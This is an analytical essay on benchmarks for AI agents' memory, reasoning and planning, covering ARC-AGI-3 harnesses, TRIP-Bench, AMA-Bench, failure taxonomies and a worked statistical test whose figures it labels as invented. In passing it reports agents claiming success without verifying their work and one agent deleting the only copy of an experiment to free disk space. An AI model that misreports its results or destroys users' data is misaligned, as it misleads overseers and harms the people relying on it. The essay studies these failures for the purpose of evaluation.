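| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. At maximum effort, the runs with the adapter also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. In those adapter runs, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI systems could finish the games.

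OpenAI's account of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helps explain the gap. In July, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, and people need about 50 moves for one of the longer levels. A model could therefore lose its record of the start of a level before finishing it. With reasoning preserved and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

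These results suggest that memory was a large part of what held Astra back in the standard harness. The model and the games were the same, so a score of 62.7% can't mean that Astra was unable to find the rules or plan a solution in the remaining games. It could do both when it still had its earlier thinking. Extra reasoning also seems to have made up for some of what was lost. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only three with the adapter, although scores that close to 100% leave little room for it to matter. (Nobody has explained why Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.)

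However, the comparison doesn't isolate memory as the cause. The adapter changes two things at once, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports a score for each alone. The adapter also preserves conclusions and half-finished plans as well as a record of events, so the model has less reasoning and planning left to do. And OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the standard harness differs from the conditions Astra was trained in, which may account for some of the 36 points.

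A better experiment would switch each feature on separately and add a run in the standard harness where the evaluator supplies correct notes on the game's rules and current state. If Astra then scored close to 99%, its own note-taking would be the likely weakness. If it stayed near 63%, something else would have to explain the gap.

### Testing the model or the whole system

The foundation originally wanted to test models with as little help as possible. It argued that testing a model with a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness, and that a future AGI won't need help designed for each new task. Its main evidence was an experiment with Opus 4.6 and a harness from Duke University. The harness raised the score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0.0% with or without it.

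This shows that a hand-built harness can work very well on one game and not at all on another. The Duke researchers had worked on three other games and had no access to the rest, so their harness apparently did carry over to one new game. The result therefore doesn't quite support the foundation's conclusion that success on familiar games fails to carry over to new ones. It also isn't evidence against features such as compaction, which nobody designed for these puzzles.

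OpenAI argues for testing the whole system because no benchmark measures a model in isolation. Every test requires choosing settings and prompts, and OpenAI thinks these should match how people use the product. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet partly agrees. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He concedes that companies will then use different settings, which he considers acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

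ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems right. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same basic interface and has to choose which notes to keep. The adapter is better for judging what people can do with a product. It is also a fairer comparison with the human testers in one respect, because although they had no notepad or code interpreter, they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

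Comparing scores from different harnesses or different sets of games is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness. Similarly, OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that it beats Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, because only OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games.

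Even a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle whether a system is AGI. ARC Prize says it isn't calling Astra AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world lacks. The benchmark also doesn't test memory, reasoning and planning separately on the same games, so its scores don't measure how well a system combines them.

### TRIP-Bench

*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same abilities in a more realistic setting, travel planning. It simulates a booking service with 18 search tools and data on 40 cities, including more than 80,000 hotels. A second language model plays the customer, who adds, changes and withdraws requirements and complains about mistakes. A conversation can last 15 user turns, involve more than 150 tool calls and exceed 200,000 tokens.

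A trip passes the strict standard if it breaks no constraint at all. The loose standard still requires a feasible trip but forgives one broken customer requirement and two lapses in planning, such as a museum visit outside opening hours. The best model overall was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on:

| Type of trip | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 49% |
| Medium | 55% | 13% |
| Hard: long conversation with many small changes | 44% | 14% |
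| Hard: requests that are impossible until the customer drops some | 18% | 0% |
| Hard: vague and shifting wishes | 20% | 0% |
| Hard: two itineraries to switch between or merge | 36% | 10% |
| Overall | 45% | 18.5% |

Newer models would probably do better, and older ones might too with more training. When Shen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on tasks of this kind, its strict score on easy trips rose from 0% to 21%.

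In their most informative experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 received all of a customer's requirements in a single message. It had no changes to keep track of, so this was close to a component test of planning. The model met the strict standard on 10.0% of trips, compared with 10.8% in conversation, so losing track of the conversation can't be the main reason for its failures.

The loose scores differ more, at 46% for the single message and 40% for the conversation. Spreading requirements over many turns may lower scores by more than that, because the simulated customer points out mistakes during a conversation but can't after a single message. Without those complaints, the conversation scores fell to 31% loose and 5% strict, though these lower scores appear to come from only about a quarter of the trips.

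TRIP-Bench's customers have no history with the assistant. *Trip+* (2026), a later benchmark, adds a profile of each traveller, which might include a fact such as a bad knee.

### AMA-Bench

In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test memory for what an agent has done. They collected logs of agents browsing the web, repairing software, querying databases and playing games, among other tasks, and wrote 12 questions about each log, 2,496 in all. The questions cover the order of events, what made an action possible, how something had changed and which details mattered. The system being tested answers questions but doesn't act, so AMA-Bench covers memory and some reasoning but very little planning.

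GPT-5.2 answered 72% of the questions correctly with the log in its context window. It did best on questions about causes (80%) and worst on picking out the essentials (60%). The smaller model Qwen3-32B scored 52% with the log in its context window. The existing memory systems that the researchers tested lowered its score to 46% or less, while their own new system raised it to 57%.

A further test, in a simulated grid world called BabyAI, separates failures in storing information, retrieving it and using it to answer questions. The model answered 46% of the questions correctly when given the exact parts of the log that contained the answer. It scored between 27% and 37%, depending on the memory system, when given the system's stored version of those parts, and between 20% and 26% when the system also had to find them. Nearly all of MemoryBank's loss came from storage, while HippoRAG2 stored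 the information better but often failed to retrieve it.

The model answered only 46% of the questions correctly even with the evidence in front of it, so a perfect memory would not have been enough.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether accurate answers go with success on tasks. They gave one agent six different kinds of memory and found that accuracy on the questions correlated with task success, at 0.96 in a text adventure and 0.98 on database work. Six is a small sample, but the ranking of the memories was clearly similar on both measures. On the database tasks, better memory raised success much less than it raised accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 13% to 57% but success only from 16% to 26%, so most of the tasks failed even with the best memory.

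### When earlier sessions have to guide later ones

Each log in AMA-Bench covers a single episode, whereas in *MemoryArena*, the benchmark with the group trips, later sessions depend on earlier ones. He et al. designed its tasks to require memory. For the web searches, they first removed every question that an agent could answer in one go, then split the rest into steps that each add a condition. But a low score on *MemoryArena* still doesn't show whether an agent would have succeeded with the right memories.

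Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, include that condition. Their benchmark follows 20 simulated users through 25 sessions each of work and daily life. The assistant has to remember facts about the user, such as a change in diet, and procedures, such as how that user posts updates at work. The user explains each of these once and leaves it out of later requests. Of the 360 tasks that require action, 303 need both kinds of memory. The table covers the tasks in which the assistant operates other software:

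| Memory available to the assistant | Steps done correctly | Whole sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memories supplied | 93.6% | 83.9% |
| Hermes, an agent harness with its own memory | 74.8% | 26.3% |
| Claude Code's own memory | 71.9% | 22.4% |
| Long context | 72.7% | 21.5% |

The table gives much better evidence about memory than the two ARC-AGI-3 scores do. The assistant completed most of the sessions when it had the right information, so missing information accounts for about 60 percentage points of the failure rate. The other 16% of sessions failed even with correct memories, which points to problems with reasoning, planning or tool use. Errors in single steps also add up, so with Claude Code's memory the assistant got 72% of the steps right but completed fewer than a quarter of the sessions.

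However, supplying the correct memories both provides the facts and shows the assistant that they are relevant. An assistant that receives a note about stairs together with the cancellation no longer has to realise that it should look for such a note. To separate these effects, an evaluator could fill the assistant's memory with every correct fact about the user and let it decide what to look up. If it still did almost as badly as before, the problem would lie in search or in noticing the need to search, rather than in storage.

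Failures to connect a fact about the user with the right procedure also made up a growing share of all failures, rising from 60% in early sessions to 73% in late ones. Qin and colleagues trained a model to manage the memory, using the correct memories as a guide during training. The overall success rate was 41% with this model, compared with 21% with Claude Code's memory.

### METR's time horizon

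METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, summarises performance on long tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It is indirect evidence of integration, because a longer task usually gives memory, reasoning and planning more chances to fail, and all three have to work until the end. But the time horizon doesn't show which one failed. If a model has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, its horizon is about 13.5 hours. Halving that risk doubles the horizon to about 27 hours, whether the model forgets fewer facts or makes better plans. METR's tasks have also become too short for the best models. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons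 of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

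## Changing an agent's run to find which capability failed

Upreti and colleagues propose using experiments to find which capability failed when an agent does poorly on a long task. The evaluator makes one controlled change to a task, called a perturbation, and compares the agent's behavior with and without it. For example, a booking tool that normally works might return an error. The results go into a profile of five scores, which they call agentic cognitive depth. They leave building a benchmark to future work, so the best evidence about the idea comes from other studies of how agents fail.

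### The five scores

A run is everything an agent does and observes while working on one task. For an agent *s* and a task *u*, it is the sequence

*τ*(*s*, *u*) = (*o*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>k</sub>, *o*<sub>k</sub>)

Each *a* is an action, such as a call to the model or a tool, and each *o* is an observation, such as a tool's output or a message from the user. In the Lisbon example, *o*<sub>0</sub> is the message about the cancelled flight, *a*<sub>1</sub> might be a flight search, and *o*<sub>1</sub> is the result with the 21:40 landing.

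The five scores for a task range from 0 to 1 and are based on this run and on runs with changed versions of the task. The agent's profile is the average of each score over many tasks. Four of the scores measure how well the agent uses parts that most agents have: control flow (which decides what happens next and when to stop), memory, tools and planning. The table shows the proposed changes applied to the Lisbon trip.

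| Criterion (component) | What it measures | Example of a change | Suggested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity (control flow) | Responding to relevant changes and ignoring irrelevant ones | Move the dinner to another day, or just reword the request | How often behaviour changes after a relevant edit, and how often it stays the same after an irrelevant one |
| Temporal continuity (memory) | Keeping facts consistent over time and updating them | State early on that the hotel's reception never closes, then show a page that says 22:00 | Consistency and recall as the gap between the two grows |
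| Multimodal coordination (tools) | Combining several tools or kinds of input | Allow only the flight search, then only the hotel search | Relative gain from all the tools over the best single one |
| Adaptive interaction (planning) | Revising a strategy after feedback | Make the booking tool return an error | How often a different approach follows a failed one |
| Metacognitive monitoring (no existing component) | Tracking and regulating the agent's own work | Remove every suitable room, so that no valid trip exists | How well confidence matches accuracy, and effort matches estimated difficulty |

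To test adaptive interaction, the evaluator injects three kinds of error. After a syntax error, such as a rejected date format, the agent should correct its request. After a capability error, such as a tool that can't make same-day bookings, it should use another tool. After a semantic error, such as a list of hotels in the wrong city, it first has to notice that something is wrong. The suggested score is too simple, because an agent that abandoned a working tool over a mistyped date would get credit for trying something different. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the initial plan, so an agent could write a poor first itinerary and still score well by responding sensibly to errors.

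The rule for multimodal coordination also needs revising. Suppose an agent completes 60% of trips with both searches, and 20% with the better of the two alone. The relative gain is (60 − 20) / 20, or 2, which is outside the scale. If the agent completes no trips with either search alone, the formula divides by zero, even though such tasks need coordination most. The plain difference, 40 percentage points here, avoids both problems.

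Metacognitive monitoring is a level above the other four because it concerns how the agent supervises them. The psychologists Nelson and Narens described metacognition as an upper layer that monitors a lower one and intervenes when necessary. An agent might combine its flight and hotel searches well but not notice that one of them is returning last year's prices. Some current agents reflect on their mistakes and retry, but Upreti and colleagues argue that these loops usually correct a single answer and don't regulate the rest of the run.

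### Having a memory and using it

An agent with a good memory store can still score low on temporal continuity, because the score depends on how the agent uses what it has stored. The Lisbon assistant had stored the remark about stairs but booked the third-floor room anyway.

Agents often make errors even after retrieving the relevant memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents with memory give stored information the right weight. In three memory systems, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. *Mem2ActBench* found that stronger memory systems more often retrieved a fact and then didn't use it, although failure to retrieve was still the largest category of error. Which of the two problems is more common evidently depends on the tasks.

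The step at which memory fails can depend on the system. In *MemSyco-Bench*, when a stored memory conflicted with other evidence, the system A-Mem failed mainly after retrieving the right memory, while LightMem failed mainly because it hadn't retrieved it. Both would get a low score for temporal continuity, but they need different repairs. Upreti and colleagues accept that problems inside one component often can't be told apart from behaviour alone, and recommend combining the scores with logs and knowledge of how the agent works.

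The profile also can't measure integration by itself, because it doesn't include tests of each capability alone.

### When a benchmark score overstates a capability

Upreti and colleagues use the term "capability overstatement" for cases where a system's benchmark score passes its threshold but its score on one of the five criteria falls below the threshold for that criterion. For example, an assistant might complete 85% of the trips in a benchmark with a pass mark of 80%, but score 0.3 for temporal continuity where the evaluator requires 0.7.

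They treat such a mismatch as evidence that the benchmark score reflects an artefact more than a real capability. This makes sense for contamination, since a model that remembers the fix for a SWE-bench problem would probably do much worse if the evaluator altered the fault. But few of the benchmark's tasks may require the capability. If only one trip in ten depends on an earlier session, an agent with no long-term memory could complete the other 90% without any shortcut. The mistake would then be to read the score as evidence of memory. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by recalculating the score on only the tasks that need memory.

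The result also depends on the evaluator's thresholds, which the paper doesn't specify. A low score isn't always a fault. Upreti and colleagues point out that a program that summarises a document in one step has little use for memory, replanning or self-monitoring.

### The agent that undoes its own repair

The paper's main example is a hypothetical coding agent that has to fix a failing test. The bug seems to be in the code that checks whether an access token has expired.

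| What the agent does | The paper's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Runs the test and reads the relevant files | Control flow and tools in use |
| Suspects that the check uses < where it should use <=, and edits the file | Planning in use |
| Runs the test again and gets a different failure | None |
| Edits the file again, overwriting part of the first edit and bringing back the < | Failure of temporal continuity (no record of its own edit) and of adaptive interaction (it treats a new error like the old one) |
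| Reports "Fixed the failing test" without running it | Failure of context sensitivity (no rule requires a check before stopping) and of adaptive interaction (it has no feedback that the plan worked) |

An end-to-end score would show one failed task, the same as for an agent that never suspected the comparison. It would not show the first repair, its reversal or the false report. Grading each step separately might also miss the problem, because each step looks reasonable by itself.

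Real agents often behave like this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. A practitioner surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly said that agents may report success even when their output fails to compile or pass validation.

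An end-to-end score can also hide harm in a successful run. In one of Rahman and colleagues' cases, an agent that ran out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

However, the diagnosis in the coding example is less certain than the table suggests. The agent may have lost track of its first edit, which would be a memory failure, or it may have remembered the edit and wrongly concluded that it caused the second failure, which would be a reasoning failure. Upreti and colleagues diagnose the failure by reading the run without changing it, but their method could test the diagnosis. An evaluator could insert 30 unrelated steps between the first edit and the second failure. If the agent then undid its repair much more often, memory would be the likely cause. If the gap made no difference, faulty reasoning would be more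 plausible.

### Overlapping scores and a missing one

The paper contains no measurements of real agents. Its profiles of typical designs are estimates, such as the low rating for metacognitive monitoring given to an agent with memory and planning. Its ratings of how well existing benchmarks cover the five criteria are also estimates, which Upreti and colleagues describe as their own qualitative reading. Neither set of estimates is evidence that the profile works.

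A single change can affect several scores, which is a problem for a future benchmark. The paper's description of control flow includes handling errors and retries, so an injected tool error tests context sensitivity as well as adaptive interaction. Spending more steps on hard tasks than on easy ones earns an agent credit for context sensitivity and can also count towards metacognitive monitoring. The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the same symptom can come from a bad choice by the agent, a faulty tool or an interaction between them.

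Upreti and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria overlap. An evaluator could measure the overlap by recording how every perturbation changes all five scores. If tool errors lowered the adaptive interaction score by 0.4 and each of the other four by less than 0.05, the scores would be reasonably separate. If tool errors lowered three scores by similar amounts, the profile would contain fewer than five useful results.

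Random variation is another difficulty. If an agent completes a task 70% of the time, two identical attempts will have different outcomes 42% of the time, so one failure after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it. An evaluator needs roughly 90 runs with the change and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%. According to the paper, the method should need only a small multiple of the runs in an ordinary evaluation, because each task runs once per perturbation. That estimate is realistic for measuring an average over 90 or more tasks, but not for finding out why an agent failed a particular task.

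The base tasks must also be sound. The paper proposes SWE-bench Pro as one source of these tasks, but OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

The most serious gap in measuring reasoning, memory and planning together is that reasoning has no score of its own. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people identified the mistake responsible for each of 486 failures and labeled the part of the agent's process where it occurred. Reasoning accounted for 60.7% of these mistakes in customer-service and other tool-use tasks and 57.1% in programming.

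Some of these mistakes would still lower one of the five scores. Qi and colleagues think that agents mainly misread the information accumulated during the run, and 46.3% of the critical mistakes in the tool-use tasks contradicted something earlier in it. That sounds much like a failure of temporal continuity. But suppose the Lisbon assistant has the landing time and the reception hours in front of it and concludes that twenty minutes is enough to get from the plane to the hotel. No score in the profile specifically measures that mistake. An evaluator could add one by supplying all the facts, changing a single premise, such as moving the landing to 19:40, and checking whether the agent's conclusion changes correctly.

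### Categories drawn from observed failures

Other researchers sort the mistakes in failed runs into categories. *AgentDebug* introduced AgentErrorBench, a set of failures annotated with five categories: memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations. Qi and colleagues, who call it AgentDebugBench, report that it contains 100 runs from ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 50 from GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and 50 from WebShop (a simulated online shop).

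Four of the categories resemble criteria in the profile. Memory corresponds to temporal continuity, planning to adaptive interaction, action roughly to the use of tools, and reflection to metacognitive monitoring. Upreti and colleagues take this kind of overlap as support for their scheme, because they started from an agent's components and the taxonomies started from observed failures. But AgentErrorBench's categories also largely follow an agent's components, so the agreement is less independent than it seems. AgentErrorBench has no separate category for reasoning, while *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has one alongside control flow and action.

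The taxonomies are useful because they come with data, which show that simply counting mistakes can be misleading. Qi and colleagues annotated 50 failed runs from AgentErrorBench and another collection and found an average of 7.6 mistakes in each. The agent later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than the critical one in each run. *Aegis* (2025), which classified 142 failed runs, therefore counted only the first subtask that failed and ignored mistakes that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome.

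Rahman and colleagues separated mistakes that start a problem from those caused by an earlier mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of the 6,967 mistakes they classified, but only about a third of those actions started a problem. Mistakes in reasoning and memory started problems much more often (69% and 74% of the time, respectively). A developer who only counted mistakes might work on improving an agent's commands when the problem began in its reasoning or memory.

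It is difficult to find where a failure began by examining a finished run. Qi and colleagues asked seven language models to identify the critical step in AgentErrorBench's failures. The best result was 19% on the household tasks, 35% on the assistant questions and 32% on shopping. In Rahman and colleagues' programming and computer-use runs, six leading models each found the first mistake in less than a third of cases. The categories assigned to mistakes are also uncertain. Two models that sorted the same mistakes agreed fairly well on ten broad families (a kappa of 0.66) but poorly on the 88 detailed types (0.30). About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

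This is a good argument for experiments like those Upreti and colleagues propose, because an evaluator who injects an error knows exactly where it is. But injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make themselves, and a benchmark built from them could miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to inject.

Some methods combine the two approaches. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step of a failed run and repeats everything after it. If the run then succeeds, that step probably mattered. The method turned a substantial share of failures into successes on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming, web questions and medical browsing. However, it identifies which step mattered, not which capability failed. Correcting the coding agent's second edit might make the run succeed whether the original error came from memory or reasoning.

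*ProbeAgent* (2026) uses explanations of observed failures to design new tests. For example, an agent that analyses data but doesn't export the requested file may make the same mistake after querying a database. Testing the explanation on a different task shows whether it applies more widely. Combining failure analysis with new tests seems more promising than using either alone, because real failures suggest what to test and the new tests can disprove an explanation.

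### Do the profiles predict failures?

Upreti and colleagues' main hypothesis is that agents with similar success rates will have different profiles, and that these differences will predict how each agent fails in use. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of a benchmark's tasks. One scores 0.9 for temporal continuity and 0.4 for adaptive interaction, and the other has the reverse scores. In use, the first should more often persist with failed approaches, and the second should more often forget or contradict earlier facts.

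The hypothesis would be wrong if agents with equal success rates had nearly identical profiles, or if their profiles differed but their failures didn't differ in the expected way. With 40 failures from each agent, the difference would be fairly clear if forgetting were involved in 60% of one agent's failures and 30% of the other's, but a difference between 50% and 40% could easily be chance. The people classifying the failures shouldn't know the agents' profiles. The test should cover many pairs of agents, because any two will differ on at least one of five scores.

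Some evidence supports the first part. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which analysed 2,790 runs by agents that search for and combine information, notes that systems can reach similar results with very different amounts of planning, evidence gathering and tool use. Successful runs also contained errors. Annotators marked 6.3% of their segments as errors, compared with 17.4% in failed runs. In *TRACE*, however, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues examined about 10,000 runs by seven models and found that certain patterns of failure recur across model families. If most agents share the same weaknesses, their profiles may differ too little to predict much.

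The second part of the hypothesis may hold only within one kind of task. Rahman and colleagues found that programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues consider these contrasts preliminary because the samples were small. If they hold up, a low score for metacognitive monitoring would matter little where good tests catch mistakes, and a high score would help little where the agent can't verify a repair. Averaging over both kinds of task would hide this difference, so a fair test of the hypothesis would compare agents separately in each setting.

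## A worked test of integration

Separate benchmarks already contain the pieces of a test of integration, but nobody seems to have combined them for reasoning, memory and planning. The test below does this for cancelled trips like the one to Lisbon. The success rates for the assistant and the people it is compared with are invented, but results credited to a named study are real.

### Three component tests and a joint task

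The evaluator writes 800 scenarios, each about a different traveller whose trip is cancelled, and randomly assigns 200 to each of four tests so that the four sets start out about equally hard.

| Test | What the assistant receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The cancellation, the replacement flight, the bookings and the traveller's old remark | Say which bookings and hotels no longer work |
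| Memory | A conversation containing the remark, six weeks of other requests, then a direct question | Repeat the remark correctly |
| Planning | The full list of requirements, and the hotels and transport available | Produce a valid trip that keeps the bookings that still work |
| Joint | The conversation, the six weeks of other requests, then "My flight's gone, please sort it out" | All of the above, without being told to |

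The memory test asks for the remark outright, so noticing that there is something to look up counts as part of integration.

The component tests have to make the same demands as the joint test. Each joint trip depends on one old remark, one set of conflicts and one new plan, so the component tests use remarks, conflicts and plans of the same kind, surrounded by the same irrelevant material. *AgentCoMa* is a good model because its arithmetic questions repeat the combined question almost word for word and supply the answer to the commonsense step, so little else changes.

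A second person should check that every joint trip needs all three abilities. *AgentCoMa* had an expert other than the question's author do this. The need for this check became clear when the researchers asked GPT-4o to write similar questions. One included the fact that wool sweaters are delicate and shouldn't be ironed, so answering it took only arithmetic. Similarly, if the cancellation message for the Lisbon trip mentioned stairs, the trip would no longer test memory.

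The evaluator can also delete the travellers' histories and run the joint trips again. If the assistant still gets 30% right, perhaps because it always books hotels with lifts, it doesn't need memory for those trips. Removing a part like this is called ablation. *M-Plan* (2026) used it on a planning agent, which performed substantially worse when it could no longer retrieve past cases. Ablation shows that a part is needed, but not whether it works as well in the joint task as it does alone.

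The trips stay private, and an outside auditor checks them, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. The closest existing joint task is *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Agents have to arrange deliveries, outings and travel for 56 simulated users, whose more than 2,000 preferences are scattered through conversations and records of browsing and orders, some of them misleading. *VitaBench 2.0* has no matched component tests.

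Each agent attempts every trip four times, because agents are inconsistent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with extended thinking off and the full history in its prompt, succeeded in 46% of attempts. It solved 65% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, and 27% of them all four times. The product rule requires the success rate per attempt, such as the 46% here, for all four tests. Counting a component as solved after one success in four would raise the prediction and create a false shortfall.

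A group of adults takes the same four tests with the same tools, including notes if the assistant can keep them. They also have to come back six weeks later, which would probably be the most expensive part of the exercise.

### Expected and observed success

| | Reasoning | Memory | Planning | Product | Joint task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

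The assistant does slightly better than people on every component and clearly worse on the joint task.

The product, 0.54, is the expected joint rate if failures in the three parts are independent. The limits described for pairs of abilities extend to three. With *r*, *m* and *p* for the three rates,

max(0, *r* + *m* + *p* − 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(*r*, *m*, *p*)

The assistant's limits are 0.45 if its failures never fall on the same trip and 0.75 if they overlap as much as possible. Its observed rate of 0.35 is below both.

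Sampling error could explain some of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate *s* on *n* tasks as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is 0.034 for the joint task. (This formula is for one run per trip, so the calculations here use only the first run.) The product inherits the errors of all three components:

SE² = (*mp*)² SE<sub>r</sub>² + (*rp*)² SE<sub>m</sub>² + (*rm*)² SE<sub>p</sub>²

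That comes to a standard error of 0.032. Combining the two standard errors gives 0.046 for the difference. The shortfall from the product is therefore 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.28. People's shortfall is about 0.01. The gap between the two shortfalls is about 0.18 (0.05 to 0.30), which makes it less likely that the joint trips are just harder than the component tests suggest.

The shortfall from the lower limit is less certain, at 0.10 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21. Because the interval includes zero, the data can't quite exclude an assistant whose parts all work as well together as they do alone, but whose failures happen to fall on different trips. That pattern would be strange, since failures tend to overlap, but of the two comparisons, only the one with the lower limit needs no assumption.

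If the true shortfall is 0.10, the evaluator needs about 520 trips per test for an 80% chance of detecting it. Benchmarks are often too small for such comparisons, and *evalci* (2026), a software package for evaluation statistics, cites earlier evidence that many standard language test sets can't support the differences researchers claim.

Using all four runs may help too. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly across tasks, four runs halve the variance. If that held here, the interval would narrow to 0.02–0.18. If the assistant gets the same result on each trip in every run, the extra runs won't narrow the interval.

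A better solution is to write all four versions of every trip, as *AgentCoMa* did with its questions. The evaluator can then count how often all three parts succeed instead of estimating it. Suppose the assistant passes all three component versions of 108 trips out of 200, and completes the joint version of 66 of those trips and 4 others. The shortfall is still 0.19, but the interval narrows to between 0.13 and 0.25, and the calculation no longer assumes that the three parts succeed independently. Miller recommends the same pairing when two models answer the same questions. The evaluator must ensure that neither the assistant nor any person remembers one version of a trip when seeing another.

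All these intervals assume that the trips are unrelated, which is why each trip has its own traveller. Miller found that when many questions share a passage of text, the true standard errors can be up to three times those calculated as if the questions were unrelated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports errors 40–60% too small, which means the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. If the true errors here were 2.1 times those reported, even the shortfall of 0.19 would no longer be clear.

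### Supplying the right memory or the right plan

The shortfall doesn't show where the joint task goes wrong, so the evaluator supplies the correct result for one part and leaves the rest to the assistant. Each condition uses 200 further trips.

| Supplied | Left to the assistant | Predicted | Observed | Shortfall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) |
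| The remark | Reasoning, planning | 0.675 | 0.60 | 0.075 (−0.02 to 0.17) |
| A plan | Reasoning, memory | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.27 (0.18 to 0.36) |
| Both | Reasoning | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) |

The assistant comes close to the predicted success rate when it is given the remark, but remains far below it when it is given a plan. Dividing its success rate on the full task by its rate when given the remark puts memory's success rate within the task at 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, compared with 0.80 when someone asks for the remark directly. The same calculation for planning gives 0.35/0.45, or 0.78, about the same as when planning is tested alone. So most of the loss comes from failures to retrieve the remark and use it in the task, and a better planner wouldn't remove it.

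The result should be compared with the prediction, not with 100%. Qin and colleagues collected results from other benchmarks that supplied correct memories, and the best success rate in *VitaBench 2.0* was only 52.7%. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of multi-step scientific questions, an average of 87% of wrong answers came after the system had retrieved the right evidence, so supplying the memory would do little for a system like that.

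It's harder to supply a plan without giving anything else away. A complete plan for Lisbon would name a hotel with a lift, so the assistant would no longer need the remark. The plan therefore has to leave a gap, such as "book a hotel for the first night that suits her". Qin and colleagues, who faced a similar problem, tested a condition in which they supplied the correct memories along with the required tools, their order and the source of each detail, but not the finished bookings or documents. The share of sessions with software tools that were completed rose from 84% with the memories alone to 94%. The Lisbon plan can't list sources, though, because listing the traveller's history would prompt the assistant to search it.

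A plan with a gap may also mislead the assistant. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), partial help lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-27B on one type of planning question from 55% to 37%, while complete help raised it to 70%. The last row of the table checks for this effect. With both the plan and the remark, the assistant succeeds on 84% of trips, so the gap in the plan isn't what holds it back.

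The evaluator also needs a control for the supplied remark, since any extra text might change the result. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* used lists of steps from different problems as its control. For the trips, the control would be a true but irrelevant remark of the same length.

The four rows also show whether the two kinds of help interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. A trip succeeds only if every part does, so the rates should multiply and the effects are best compared as ratios. The effect of supplying the remark is similar in both cases, multiplying the success rate by 1.7 without a plan and by 1.9 with one. The interaction looks stronger in percentage points, where the gains are 25 and 39. This is a rough check, with only 200 trips per condition. The ratio between the two effects is 1.09, with an interval from about 0.83 to 1.43.

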